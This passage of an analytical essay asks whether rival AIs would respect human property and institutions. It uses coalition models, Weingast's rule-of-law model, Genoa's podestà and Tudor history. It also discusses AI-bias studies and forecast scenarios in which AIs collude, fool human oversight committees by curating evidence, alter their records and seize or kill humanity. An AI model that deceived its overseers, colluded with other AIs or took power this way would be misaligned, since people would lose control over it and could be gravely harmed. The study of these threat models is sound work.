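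A rule that protected all AIs and no humans would be much simpler, which makes it more worrying. Assadi replies that most of the world's many natural divisions never lead to war, let alone extermination. Assadi traces wars of extermination mostly to irrational ideology, as in the Holocaust, or to forces that one side built as a deterrent and then used to keep its threats believable. Neither explains why every AI would side against every human. If AIs spend years working in human companies and governments, any conflict might instead be between mixed groups of people and AIs. Assadi also finds today's AIs culturally familiar and rates Claude's moral reasoning above that of any politician.

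Humans could still create a dangerous division between themselves and AIs by keeping AIs as property, and Assadi notes that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate massacres. In 1804, just after Haiti won its independence, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French. But he spared some Polish soldiers who had defected from Napoleon's army, so earlier cooperation could matter even in the worst circumstances.

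Nazi Germany provides stronger evidence that ties between groups can protect people. The regime deported and murdered most of the Jews who were still in the country, but it repeatedly put off deporting those who were married to non-Jews, partly because it feared how their non-Jewish relatives would react. Most of the Jews who survived the war openly in Germany belonged to such marriages. But their spouses stood by them out of love, often at great risk, and an AI that had merely worked beside humans might not do the same.

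Assadi's reply is also mainly about war, and AIs may not need a war to take what humans own. A company with human and AI shareholders keeps a register of who owns each share, so the human shares are easy to identify even though mixed workplaces blur people's loyalties. If the AIs controlled the company and the courts, they could cancel those shares in an afternoon without interrupting anybody's work.

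Governments have seized foreigners' property while respecting that of their own citizens. During the First World War, the United States took German-owned property, including the American business of the drug company Bayer, which it auctioned for about $5 million in December 1918. American investors did not conclude that their own shares were in danger. Congress later agreed to return much of what the government had taken, so the seizure was milder than the one people fear from AIs. But it shows that a modern economy can survive a large, selective seizure if everyone knows who the targets are.

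### Coalitions that stop at the humans

Even without a social boundary, the balance of power alone can lead looters to stop at a certain point. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained how in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), a paper about rulers who cannot make binding promises to each other, such as the men around Stalin. Applying it to AIs is only an illustration.

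Everyone in the model has a fixed amount of power. In the simplest version of the model, a coalition can throw out everybody else if it holds more than half of the total power. A smaller group within the coalition might then throw out the other members. A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group that both holds more than half of the coalition's power and is itself self-enforcing. A single party is always self-enforcing, so a coalition of two parties with unequal power never is, because the stronger party holds more than half of their combined power and can throw out the weaker.

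If several self-enforcing coalitions are strong enough to take over, the one with the least total power does so. Its members divide everything in proportion to their power, so each member gets a larger share the less total power the coalition has. If no such coalition exists, nobody gets thrown out.

Suppose three AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and humans have 0.1. The total is 12.1, so a coalition needs more than 6.05.

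- No AI can win alone, because the strongest has only 5.
- Any two AIs could win, with 7, 8 or 9 between them, but the stronger would then throw out the weaker. In the pair with 3 and 4, for example, the AI with 4 has more than half of 7. The weaker AI can foresee this and will not join.
- Two AIs and the humans would do no better. With 3, 4 and 0.1 the total is 7.1, and the AI with 4 again has more than half. The AI with 5 would dominate either of the other two combinations.
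- The three AIs together have 12, which is enough to win. None of them has more than half of 12, and no two of them could stay together after throwing out the third. The coalition is self-enforcing.

So the three AIs throw out the humans and stop. They can do this without kindness, trust, or agreement about what makes humans different. Each AI can see that none of them will be looted next, because that would leave two AIs, one of which would destroy the other. Fear of being next therefore wouldn't protect humans in this case.

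Humans would do much better with a power of 2. They could then join the AIs with powers of 3 and 4 to form a coalition with 9 of the total 14. No member would have more than half of the coalition's power, and no pair would be stable. This is also the weakest self-enforcing coalition able to take over, so it would throw out the strongest AI and keep the humans.

With only two AIs, a similar amount of power makes humans a buffer between them. For example, the AIs could have 4 and 5 units of power and the humans 2.

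- Nobody has more than 5.5 alone.
- The AIs could throw out the humans with their combined 9, but the stronger would then have more than half of what was left and could remove the weaker.
- Either AI could join the humans and throw out the other AI, but it would then overpower the humans. They would be foolish to agree.

No smaller coalition is both strong enough and self-enforcing, so everyone stays in the coalition. The weaker AI protects the humans out of self-interest, much as Britain wanted Siam as a buffer between its territory and France's.

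If humans have only 0.5, the total falls to 9.5 and the stronger AI needs more than 4.75. It has 5, so it removes the other AI and the humans without help. Humans would need a power of at least 1 to prevent this.

Two equally powerful AIs are bad for humans in a different way. If each AI has 5 units of power and the humans have 2, neither AI can win alone because neither has more than half of the total. Together they can throw out the humans. Each AI then has exactly half of the remaining power, which is not enough to remove the other, so their alliance lasts.

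This last result depends on an exact tie, and the paper sets exact ties aside in its main analysis. If one of the AIs had 5.1 instead of 5, it could overpower its partner once the humans were gone, so the partner would want to keep the humans. Real AIs would rarely know their relative strength so precisely, and a cautious one might keep humans around in case its partner is stronger.

An AI might not bother to protect humans if defence were easier than attack. The model also covers cases in which a coalition needs more than a simple majority of the power to remove anyone. Suppose it needs 60 percent, and humans have 2 units of power while two AIs have 4 and 5. Together the AIs have 82 percent, so they can remove the humans. The stronger AI then has only 56 percent of the remaining power, which is too little to remove the weaker one. Better defences make the AIs safer from each other, so neither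 needs the humans any more.

Binding promises would have the same effect. The weaker AI keeps the humans as allies only because it can't trust the stronger AI to leave it alone afterwards. If the two AIs could verify a promise of peace by inspecting each other's minds, they could safely divide the humans' property. In this model, distrust among AIs protects humans, but only when humans have enough power to change who wins.

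The illustration assumes that fighting uses up no resources, that everyone knows how strong the others are, and that winners don't become stronger by taking the losers' resources. Real AIs might hesitate to attack because fighting would use up resources and they could misjudge their rivals' strength, but they might attack sooner because winning would make them stronger. The illustration also treats humanity as one party, when some people might be glad to help an AI against the rest.

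Some AIs could have good reason to worry about expropriation. When all the parties are about equally strong, only coalitions of one, three, seven, fifteen and so on can last. If there were four similar AIs, three of them could throw out the fourth. An AI that expected to be the fourth would want strong general rules against expropriation, and humans might benefit from its support for those rules. But the other three would have no reason to adopt them.

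### A ruler and two groups

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin assume that power decides everything. Law is supposed to change that by getting people to resist a robber together. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) examines when people will do this, and treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens.

In Weingast's model, a ruler faces two groups and can stay in power with the support of either. When the ruler robs one group, both must resist to stop the robbery. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the victims lose 3 in a robbery and that each group loses 1 if it resists. If this happens only once, the group that wasn't robbed would lose 1 by helping and gain nothing, so it doesn't resist. The victims would only lose another 1 by resisting alone, so they don't resist either, and the robbery succeeds.

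If the game goes on for many rounds, each group can promise to help the other unless the other has ever refused to help. A group that refuses then saves 1 today but may lose 3 in every later round, once the ruler notices that it has no allies. Both groups therefore resist any robbery, and a ruler who expects this robs nobody. This is the general rule of law, and it is stable because nobody gains by abandoning it alone.

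The ruler can also rob the same group in every round, and this arrangement is stable because the favoured group never helps and the victims know that resisting alone is useless. The ruler can even pass on 1 of the 3 to the favoured group, which then does better than it would under equal law.

Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s the Crown attacked the political rights of the Whigs, one of the country's two main parties, while the Tories stood by or helped. The Tories defended general limits on royal power only after James II turned on them as well. The two parties joined forces against him in 1688, and the following year they agreed on a list of things no future king could do.

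Among AIs, the ruler might be the strongest AI, and the two groups might be the weaker AIs and the humans. Both outcomes are stable, so history may decide between them. That would give humans a real advantage, because the AIs would begin with laws that already treat robbing humans as a crime. They would have to agree on a new rule before any of them could be sure that the others would tolerate such a robbery.

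However, equal law survives in this model because each group may one day need the other's help. If human resistance added nothing to the weaker AIs' chances, humans could not punish them by refusing to help them resist the ruler. The weaker AIs could form a pact among themselves and let the ruler take whatever humans had. As in the coalition model, humans would need some power of their own, even if it was much less than any AI's.

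*The logic of commitment*, a chapter on the rule of law, takes a more hopeful view and argues that law tends to last longer when it is more equal. This might be true partly because equal law gives more people a stake in defending it. But almost every known society with a political hierarchy has had laws that favoured its elite, and many of those societies lasted for centuries.

The history of the United States gives some support to both sides. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* finds that American democracy would have been self-enforcing by about 1800 if not for slavery, which repeatedly threatened the nation until the Civil War. Excluding enslaved people had seemed convenient for white Americans, but it eventually led them to kill one another in enormous numbers. After the war, self-enforcing democracy re-emerged, but only for white men. Democracy could evidently be stable while excluding most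 of the population, as long as white men had stopped fighting one another over the people it excluded.

White Americans fought the Civil War partly because many of them had come to think slavery was wrong. Others feared that slaveholders would dominate the federal government, or that slave labour would take over the western territories. AIs without moral concern for humans could still quarrel over what to do with human property, so refusing to respect that property might not bring them peace. But they might settle the quarrel by dividing the property, as Poland's neighbours divided Poland.

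### Monks, bankers and villagers

The closest historical parallel to humans living off their property may be the monks and nuns of Tudor England. In the 1530s they held perhaps a quarter of the country's land and lived largely on its rents. Their ownership was as old and as well documented as anyone's. Henry VIII took nearly all of this land between 1536 and 1540.

He did so within the law. Parliament closed the smaller monasteries in 1536, after royal inspectors reported that they were full of vice. Henry's agents then pressed the larger ones to surrender one at a time. Most of the monks who cooperated got pensions. The abbots of Glastonbury, Reading and Colchester refused to surrender and were executed. Tens of thousands of people in the north rebelled to defend the monasteries and other old customs. Henry promised to hear their complaints, waited for them to go home, and then had about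 two hundred of them executed.

Parliament was careful with everybody else's property. It protected other people's leases and rents on monastic land, and a new royal court dealt with the monasteries' tenants and creditors. The Crown soon sold much of the land to nobles, gentry and merchants, who did not intend to give it back. When Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, Parliament made sure the new owners could keep their estates before it accepted the Pope's authority again.

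The robbery set a precedent, but mostly for taking other religious property. Cardinal Wolsey had already closed about thirty small religious houses in the 1520s to pay for his colleges. In 1547 the government of Edward VI took the chantries, which were endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead. Ordinary landowners stayed safe, and many grew rich. The looting could stop at Church property because it was easy to distinguish from lay property. Grace feared that AIs might similarly take human property and leave each other's alone.

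The economy did not collapse either. Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer (2021), in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, found that parishes with more monastic income before the closures later had more textile mills and more people working outside farming. They link this to the market in land that the sales created. The new owners had secure titles, as in Japan after its land reform.

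Assadi could fairly answer that the monasteries were an unusual target. Monks had no children to defend their inheritance, and Protestants thought much of what monks did was worthless or sinful. Henry had also just broken with the Pope, to whom the monks had traditionally been loyal. But humans in an AI economy might be just as easy to single out, and AIs might think even less of human work.

Mexico shows how a government can protect some owners well enough for the economy to grow, while others have almost no protection. In *The Politics of Property Rights* (2003), Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer studied the years from 1876 to 1929 to find out why Mexican industry had attracted so much investment under Porfirio Díaz, a dictator whom no court could restrain, and why much of it survived the revolution that followed.

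They answer that investors need a government to protect their own property, but not everyone's. Díaz gave favoured bankers and manufacturers valuable privileges, such as limits on new competition. The bankers shared the profits with powerful politicians, some of whom sat on the banks' boards. Díaz's promises to the bankers were believable because robbing them would also have cost these politicians money, and he needed their support.

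Villagers had no such partners. During the same decades many villages lost land to estates and surveying companies, often through the courts, and by 1910 most rural families owned no land. Factory owners did not see this as a warning and kept building, and for a long time they were right not to worry. Excluding the villagers eventually backfired because they could fight. Many of the dispossessed joined the revolution in 1910, and a revolutionary government later seized the banks' reserves.

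Humans might try to copy the bankers by giving powerful AIs a share in human wealth. An AI that earned fees from managing people's savings would lose those fees if another AI took the savings. But Díaz's politicians probably could not have run the banks as well as the bankers did, so it made sense for them to take a share of the profits and leave the bankers in charge. AIs that managed human savings would already be doing all the work, and might prefer to keep the whole amount.

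### Do language models favour other AIs?

Researchers have begun to test whether AI models already treat humans and AIs differently. An existing preference for AIs would make it easier for future AIs to respect each other's property and not ours, although they could also do so for purely strategic reasons.

The best-known experiment appears in *AI–AI bias*, by Laurito, Davis and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). They collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models describe the same items. The same models then chose between a human and an AI description of each item. On products, they picked the AI version 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the human judges.

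The models did not know who had written each text, so they were responding to its style, but this could still disadvantage people. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) suggested in *AI AI Bias*, an earlier version of the work, that sellers and job applicants might have to pay for an AI's help to compete at all. The human comparison was fairly weak because it relied on a small number of research assistants. In the earlier version, they also tended to prefer GPT-4's abstracts, so GPT-4 may simply have written better ones.

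A shared taste is also different from loyalty to one's own kind. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the choices to test whether each model especially liked its own writing. The extra preference was only 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an effect of 5 points, but it might have missed one of 3. In the runs with suitable records, a typical model settled about 40 percent of items solely by the order of the descriptions, which probably hid part of its real preference.

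In simulated hiring, by contrast, models that screened job applications preferred CVs they had written themselves, even over those by other models. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. Simple measures aimed at the models' ability to recognise their own work cut the bias by more than half. If AIs mostly favoured their own model, they might divide into rival families instead of uniting against humans, but people who wrote their own CVs still did worst in the simulations.

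Some models favor AI as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that changing a job title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10 percent when all other details stayed the same. This bias could easily come from excited writing about AI in the training data, and it is little evidence of whom the models would side with.

It's also hard to measure whom AI systems trust. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked models how much they trusted human experts and algorithms, and separately had the models choose between them after seeing examples of how both had performed. The two methods gave conflicting results, so a model's stated opinion of humans may be a poor guide to what it would do.

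Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) ran the experiment most relevant to group loyalty, in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. They gave twelve open models questions with one correct answer, then showed each model seven other participants who all agreed on the same wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time when the participants had no labels, 17.4 percent when they were labelled as AI assistants, and 11.8 percent when they were labelled as human. The human figure is too close to the unlabelled one to count as a difference.

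The models gave extra weight to AIs without clearly discounting humans. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may teach models to defer to people, or that the models assumed the unlabelled participants were human. The effect was much smaller than in people, whose conformity rose from 32 to 58 percent in a 1990 experiment when the wrong answers came from their own group. Most of the models' bias disappeared when they had to reason step by step before answering, which is encouraging because more capable AIs usually reason before they act.

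The models were more likely to follow a wrong majority from their own group when one member of the other group gave the right answer. Averaged over several kinds of group, they followed the majority 21.4 percent of the time in that case, compared with 16.7 percent when no one dissented. The increase was smallest when the dissenter was human, but a lone human who objected still might not help if AIs agreed among themselves on something false or unfair.

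The models reacted much more strongly to arbitrary groups. Soffer and colleagues told them that they belonged to Group Blue and that some of the others belonged to Group Green. Conformity to a wrong Green majority fell to 4.2 percent, a far bigger drop than for humans or for a rival family of models. Current models apparently adopt almost any group division they are given. Grace's advice therefore looks sensible, since a system that labelled every participant as human or AI would constantly remind the models of the division that humans most need them to ignore.

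## Human institutions as neutral ground between rival AIs

If future AIs take sides as readily as current models do, they may split into factions that distrust one another as much as they distrust humans. These factions would need a way to settle disputes, and none would want a rival to be the judge. They might therefore keep human courts, offices or elections as neutral ground, which they all leave alone because none wants a rival to control it. This argument requires only that AIs fear each other's judges, whereas in the property argument they spare humans for fear of being robbed next.

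Human institutions could do three different jobs for AIs. The first is to provide a ready-made focal point, which existing courts could do much as property law might. Two AIs that disagree about a data centre already have a contract, a court that can hear the case and a long record of past decisions, so using them may be easier than agreeing on a new code. But this job doesn't require living humans, so AIs could keep using English contract law even after getting rid of the English. Much of Europe came to use the emperor Justinian's law after scholars in Bologna began teaching it around 1100, more than five centuries after his death.

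Humans could also arbitrate between rival AIs if they had no stake in the result. A judge who gains nothing whichever AI wins has less reason to cheat than a third AI that hopes to weaken both. This job does require living people, though not many. But humans would probably have a stake, since they need land and energy that the AIs want, and a human judge would be tempted to rule for whichever AI promised to treat people better.

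Human approval might also give a decision legitimacy, meaning that others accept it because of who made it. Other AIs might obey an AI more willingly if an elected parliament backed it. That would protect humans only as long as the other AIs cared about human approval.

### The Many Kings Problem

In *The Many Kings Problem* (2026), Yooin Song, an independent researcher in Seoul, bases a theory of human survival on the idea that human institutions could serve as neutral ground between rival AIs. Song assumes that AIs will surpass people at everything, so humans will be unable to control them and will have no special skills to offer. But Song thinks the AIs will still lack a way to settle disputes about who is in charge.

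Song imagines AIs that share electricity, storage and computing power through an agreed queue. One group of machines correctly concludes that everyone's survival depends on its work, so it jumps the queue and prevents a catastrophe. The AIs must then decide who may declare an emergency, who checks such claims afterwards, and whether this case sets a precedent. More intelligent AIs would make better arguments on every side, but Song sees no reason why they would agree.

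AIs with different designs and training may not even agree on what counts as good evidence or a valid claim to authority. Song expects competition to make this worse because, in an idea taken from Schelling, a faction that refuses to reconsider its basic principles can bargain harder than one open to persuasion. The principles would work rather like religions. Some factions might treat their founding code as sacred, while others might believe all authority comes from humans, who built the first AIs.

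According to Song, AIs that cannot end their disputes will keep an outside authority if

savings from the disputes it ends > cost of keeping it,

and if no other authority would do the job more cheaply. The outsider doesn't have to be clever. A supreme court's ruling ends a case because of the court's position, and a law professor's better-argued opinion doesn't.

An AI making this calculation would count only the humans it needed. A few thousand judges and clerks could hear many cases, so the benefit would not justify keeping the other eight billion people. Song could answer that judges have authority only because they speak for humanity, but the AIs would have to agree.

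### Slow disputes and fast ones

Song does not expect humans to settle every kind of dispute. Their chances depend largely on how long the AIs can wait for an answer:

- Where does the system's authority come from? Humans have a good claim to answer this because they founded the system, and AIs would not need a fresh answer every second.
- Who has the last word? This depends on where everyone expects arguments to stop, and such expectations form slowly.
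- What does a rule mean when it conflicts with another? Humans can decide this if the AIs can wait for a hearing.
- Who may suspend the rules in an emergency? The AIs may need an answer at once, so humans could often do no more than review the decision later.

Even the slow disputes might be too fast for humans. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed forecast written as a story, describes a group of AIs that gets through a century's worth of experience in six months. At that speed, a one-year lawsuit would last two centuries for the AIs.

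Humans also most need protection during emergencies. If an AI declares an emergency and seizes humans' power stations, it will control them before any court can meet. A later review helps only if somebody can make the AI give them back.

Song cites networks that run on fixed computer code as early evidence that rules cannot settle every dispute about themselves. A good example is the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, where in 2016 somebody exploited a flaw in a program to take about $50 million worth of the currency. The code had allowed this, and it could not settle whether the users should undo it. Most adopted a new version of the network that returned the money, but a minority kept the old version running as a separate currency. This supports Song's point about code, but the users split up instead of turning to a neutral judge, and AIs could do the same by dividing the Earth among themselves.

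### Can AIs act without agreeing?

Song also appeals to a theorem that Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002. It concerns groups that vote on several connected questions. Suppose three AIs are discussing whether they may take land from humans:

| | Human courts have lost their authority | If they have, human land is free to take | Human land is free to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
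| Second AI | Yes | No | No |
| Third AI | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

One majority of the AIs accepts the first reason for taking the land and a different majority accepts the second, but most of the AIs reject the conclusion that follows from the two together. The majority's opinions are therefore inconsistent, even though each AI's own opinions are consistent. List and Pettit showed that no voting method can rule out such inconsistency if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, counts all voters equally, applies the same rule to every question and answers every question.

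Song is right that more computing power cannot get around a mathematical proof, but a group can give up one of the theorem's conditions, as human courts and committees do all the time. The three AIs could vote only on the two reasons and accept whatever follows, in which case they would take the land. They could vote only on the conclusion, in which case they would leave the land alone, or they could let the strongest AI decide. The group can therefore still act, although the theorem shows that every method has a drawback.

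The members of a coalition also only need to agree on what to do. One AI might think humans have lost their right to the land, and another that they never had it, but both will take the land. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on who should have final authority in Europe, but they still defeated Germany together.

The weakest step in Song's argument is probably the claim that AIs would have to be unanimous before they could dispose of humans. A strong enough coalition can ignore the other AIs' objections, and an AI that can kill humans without threatening its rivals may not need a coalition at all. Song concludes that no AI could dispose of humans because none would have the authority to do it, but a lack of authority would not by itself prevent an AI from doing it.

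Elsewhere Song is more cautious and accepts that some factions will have no use for humans. People would then be safe only while the factions that did find them useful were strong, and disagreement among AIs would do little by itself to protect humans.

Song describes results that would count against the theory. One is an experiment in which factions with unshakeable principles fall apart sooner than factions willing to change their minds. Another is a varied population of AIs that settles on one constitution without being forced to. Such tests could show whether AIs go on disagreeing, but the theory would still need an explanation of why disagreement protects humans.

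### Merging and copying

Song warns that AIs might absorb one another's minds, which human kings could not do even when they conquered each other. A company could merge two models by combining their weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. It could also train one model to imitate another, or buy up the data centres where a rival runs. Any of these could remove a different way of thinking far more easily than a war could.

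Song treats this as a central problem for the theory. A handful of companies with overlapping infrastructure now build the most advanced AIs, and Song concedes that lasting coexistence should not be expected under these conditions. The hopeful part of the theory therefore applies to a world with more independent developers than ours. Song wants people to preserve the differences between AIs and considers training them all toward the same judgments a serious moral choice.

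AIs might also combine without losing their separate goals. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes an American AI that lets Chinese hackers steal it and then joins China's leading AI in something like a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of the two work side by side throughout one company, so neither can easily betray the other and they don't need a human judge.

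### An outsider to govern Genoa

The best historical case for neutral ground is the podestà, an outsider whom many medieval Italian cities hired to govern them, often for a single year. In *Building a State*, the economic historian Avner Greif explains how this worked in Genoa, where two clans, the Maneciano and the Carmadino, had the ships and soldiers to dominate the city.

From 1099 the Genoese elected consuls, who had no power over the clans. The clans kept the peace for half a century because each could hurt the other, but relying on this deterrence held back the city's trade. Genoa could have obtained more trading rights in foreign ports, but a richer city would have tempted the clans more to seize control, and each would have had to spend more on defending itself. Greif compares Genoa with Pisa, a smaller city dominated by a single clan. Pisa acquired trading rights all over the Mediterranean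 much sooner.

In 1154 the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa threatened Genoa, and the clans began to cooperate. When the threat faded ten years later, they went to war with each other. The Genoese tried a podestà in 1191, but the fighting resumed after his term. Three years later Barbarossa's son Henry VI demanded ships for an attack on Sicily, and the Carmadino clan refused to help unless the city changed its government. The emperor's agent suggested a podestà. When the podestà died during the campaign, the Genoese chose his successor without asking the emperor.

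The podestà was judge, administrator and military commander. He brought his own soldiers and judges, and the city paid him generously. Neither he nor his close relatives could marry, buy property, do business or socialise in Genoa. At first he moved from one district to another to avoid growing close to any district's controlling clan. When his term ended, he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, and then keep away for several years.

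Historians have disagreed about why this worked. Some thought the podestà was merely a good administrator, but that would not explain why the clans fought under the consuls, when they had just as much to gain from cooperating. Others thought he was strong enough to impose peace, but then he could have made himself dictator, and no podestà of Genoa ever tried.

In Greif's model the podestà is weaker than either clan but strong enough to decide a fight between them. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one clan has 1,000 soldiers, the other has 900, the podestà has 300, and the larger force always wins. If the bigger clan attacks, it will face 1,200 soldiers and lose. The smaller clan has even less chance. In this simplified version, peace requires that

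gap between the clans < podestà's strength < strength of either clan.

The bigger clan could try to bribe the podestà, but after winning it would never pay him more than the cost of fighting him, which would be low because he has only 300 soldiers. As long as his wages exceed that amount, he does better by staying loyal. He helps the clan under attack only if it also fights, which gives that clan a reason to defend itself.

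The rules that kept the podestà apart from Genoese society fit this explanation well, because marriages and shared businesses would have given a clan other ways to reward him. Genoa's trade grew by at least 6 percent a year in the two decades or so after the civil war, compared with 3 percent before. By 1314 it was worth more than 46 times as much as in 1160. The earlier period included much of the fighting, so some of the later growth was recovery rather than an effect of the new system.

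### What power would humans need?

Humans could do the podestà's job only if they could tip the balance between AIs, which is much the same condition as in the coalition model. They might meet it as long as they ran the power stations and could cut off any AI that attacked another. A court without such power would be more like the Genoese consuls, who could coordinate the clans but not restrain them.

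The podestà also had advantages that humans would lack. He had a home in another city and could find work elsewhere if he built a good reputation. Humans would have to live with whichever AI won, and that AI could threaten them or offer them favours. Genoa could limit the podestà's stake in the city by forbidding him to own property there. Humans have a stake in the whole Earth, so no such rule could make them disinterested.

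The office of podestà did not guarantee a neutral governor. In Pisa the first podestà served the emperor, and the city's dominant clan then controlled the post for decades. Pisa began to appoint outsiders only after a war in 1237.

Even Genoa's system eventually broke down, in 1339, and the city had 39 revolts and civil wars over the next two hundred years. The clans had kept their soldiers, fortified houses and feuds, and no podestà had much reason to disarm them. As Genoa grew richer, the reward for seizing it grew too, while the punishment for a failed attempt stayed limited. Newly rich families also formed armed factions. A similar system for AIs might fail much sooner. *AI 2027* suggests that an economy run by robots could double in about a year, and at that rate it would grow 46-fold in under six years.

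Another Genoese institution later survived among the city's warring factions. After losing a war to Venice in 1381, Genoa could not pay its debts and handed over much of its tax revenue to its creditors, who formed the Bank of San Giorgio. The bank came to govern most of the towns in Genoa's territory. Machiavelli observed that whoever took power in the city had to respect the bank's rights, because it had "arms, money, and influence" and would certainly rebel if they did not. The bank's members resemble the human rentiers in the property argument, except that they could defend themselves.

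### Starting again without humans

AIs could write new laws and appoint new judges to take over once humans were gone, as in one of the four scenarios above. Song would answer that nobody could say what gave the new judges their authority, but many revolutionary governments survive the same problem.

The changeover would be dangerous for the AIs, because they would have abandoned the old rules but would not yet trust the new ones. In an online discussion, one commenter argued that this gives humans an advantage in making deals. Humans can bind themselves through courts that they mean to keep, whereas AIs planning a takeover would already be lying and breaking the law, so they would have less reason to believe one another. The commenter added that revolutionaries often turn on each other. Another participant replied that, rather than rely on promises, the AIs would try to ensure that each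 still had bargaining power after the takeover, as in the coalition of three AIs described in the previous section.

### A judge that the AIs build themselves

Rival AIs could also design a new AI together to enforce an agreement between them. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned and have different goals, but both prefer to avoid war. They propose replacing themselves with a jointly built AI called Consensus-1. It serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals, though the American and Chinese governments believe it will look after both countries. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

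In the forecast, neither AI would need to trust the other, because both sides replace their old systems gradually while each monitors the other. If one side breaks the agreement when the change is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own machines that already run the new AI, as well as all of its rival's machines. It could hide some data centres, but the new AI would search for them.

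The AI Futures Project's later scenario has three AIs, one of which is aligned with humans. They agree to divide outer space and design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal, but they need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. In the meantime, most of the world's AI computing power is switched off, and inspectors from several countries watch the data centres still running. Humans serve as neutral ground for about a year until Consensus-1 replaces them in that role, and they survive because one of the three AIs cares about them.

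A reader of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* pointed out that this Consensus-1 could also use robotic police to enforce ownership among humans. People might then keep buying and selling as before, but they would depend on a judge they had not designed and could not overrule.

These stories are forecasts by people who expect AIs to be very capable, so they are better evidence that the idea is coherent than that it would work. The later story was first drafted with an ending without Consensus-1, and then with one in which Consensus-1 enforced a treaty that served many nations. Both endings ran into problems, but the idea of Consensus-1 came from the earlier forecast.

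Assadi's doubts about jointly built AIs also apply here, because one builder could hide a back door that the others miss. Even in the AI Futures scenario, the three AIs are not entirely confident that Consensus-1 will keep their bargain.

Back doors are especially worrying if the new AI will run on most of the world's chips, because whoever controlled it would control almost everything, while a clan that won over the podestà gained only a small company of soldiers. Suspicious AIs might therefore prefer a weak judge. But that judge could also be an AI, built with just enough force to tip a fight and replaced every year, as Genoa replaced its podestà. Assadi's doubts would help humans only if the AIs' next choice were a human judge. They might instead prefer to have no judge and rely on deterrence, as the Genoese clans did for half a century.

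### Fooling the judge

A human arbiter may also be easy to manipulate. In *AI 2027*, the company's oversight committee votes six to four to keep using an AI that some researchers suspect of working against them. That AI's successor learns which evidence would alarm the committee and which would reassure it, and makes sure the members see only the reassuring kind. The members already want to believe that all is well, so the AI doesn't need unusual powers of persuasion.

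Human judges might do better with an AI arguing on each side, as Brin hopes. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, an honest AI and a deceptive one spend a week testing each other. The deceptive one has already altered its records and draws attention to everything suspicious about its opponent. The results confuse the human scientists, but the American government correctly decides that the deceptive AI is probably misaligned and shuts it down. Most Chinese experts, advised by an AI secretly allied with the deceptive one, lean toward the opposite view.

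Genoa protected its podestà by keeping him away from the clans. Humans could not keep a judge away from AIs in the same way, because the judge would need AIs to explain the case.

If two equally persuasive AIs argued opposite sides to a human judge, the verdict might be close to random. AIs that only wanted to end their dispute might accept that, and Song suggests that some factions might value humans as an unpredictable oracle. But the AIs could get a random answer more easily by each committing to a secret number and then combining the two in a way that neither controlled.

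### Offices that outlast their power

AIs could also keep a human institution but stop following its rulings. Song describes how the AIs might accept the rulings at first, then narrow the range of cases the institution may hear and ignore some of its decisions. Eventually they bring it a serious dispute and find that its ruling doesn't settle it. Song sees the same decline in the review boards that some online platforms set up and then gradually disregard. In *AI 2027*, human leaders and managers still appear to do their jobs long after the machines have taken over the real decisions.

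Japan's emperors kept their office in this condition for centuries. Warriors held most of the real power from the late twelfth century until 1868, but the shoguns, their military rulers, still sought formal appointment from the emperor, partly because it raised them above rival lords. This supports Song's view that an old source of legitimacy can survive among much stronger parties. But the emperors did not always live well. Go-Kashiwabara came to the throne in 1500 and waited more than twenty years for his enthronement ceremony because the court could not afford it. Ordinary people gained even less from the arrangement, since warlords left the throne in place but fought one another across the country for more than a century.

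## Could humans keep their legal rights and still lose?

Humans could end up like Japan's emperors, with titles but little power, even if no AI robbed or attacked them and the courts upheld every deed and share certificate. Prices could rise beyond what people can pay, new taxes could take what they own, and anyone who spent money on humans could lose out to competitors who didn't. Rivalry among AIs would prevent none of this and could make some of it worse.

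### A city owned by mice

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose founding laws give most of the property to ordinary mice. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board marked with different options. The human residents must obey, and must use the mice's property for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the power, because the starting position is so unstable. They don't claim to know when the arrangement would end or what would replace it.

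Suppose mice had legal rights over a city, and humans wanted control of it. The humans might not need to change the laws, because somebody has to write the options the mice choose from and decide what benefits a mouse. If two groups of humans competed for the city, each would try to get those jobs, and the mice would gain nothing from the contest. Humans could be in the same position if rival AI systems competed to do those jobs for them.

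The law does sometimes protect owners who understand nothing about it. When the hotel owner Leona Helmsley died in 2007, she left $12 million in trust for her dog, Trouble, which a judge later cut to $2 million. But Trouble's money was safe because the people who enforced the trust had no claim to it, whereas in the city of mice, everyone able to enforce the law would gain by bending it.

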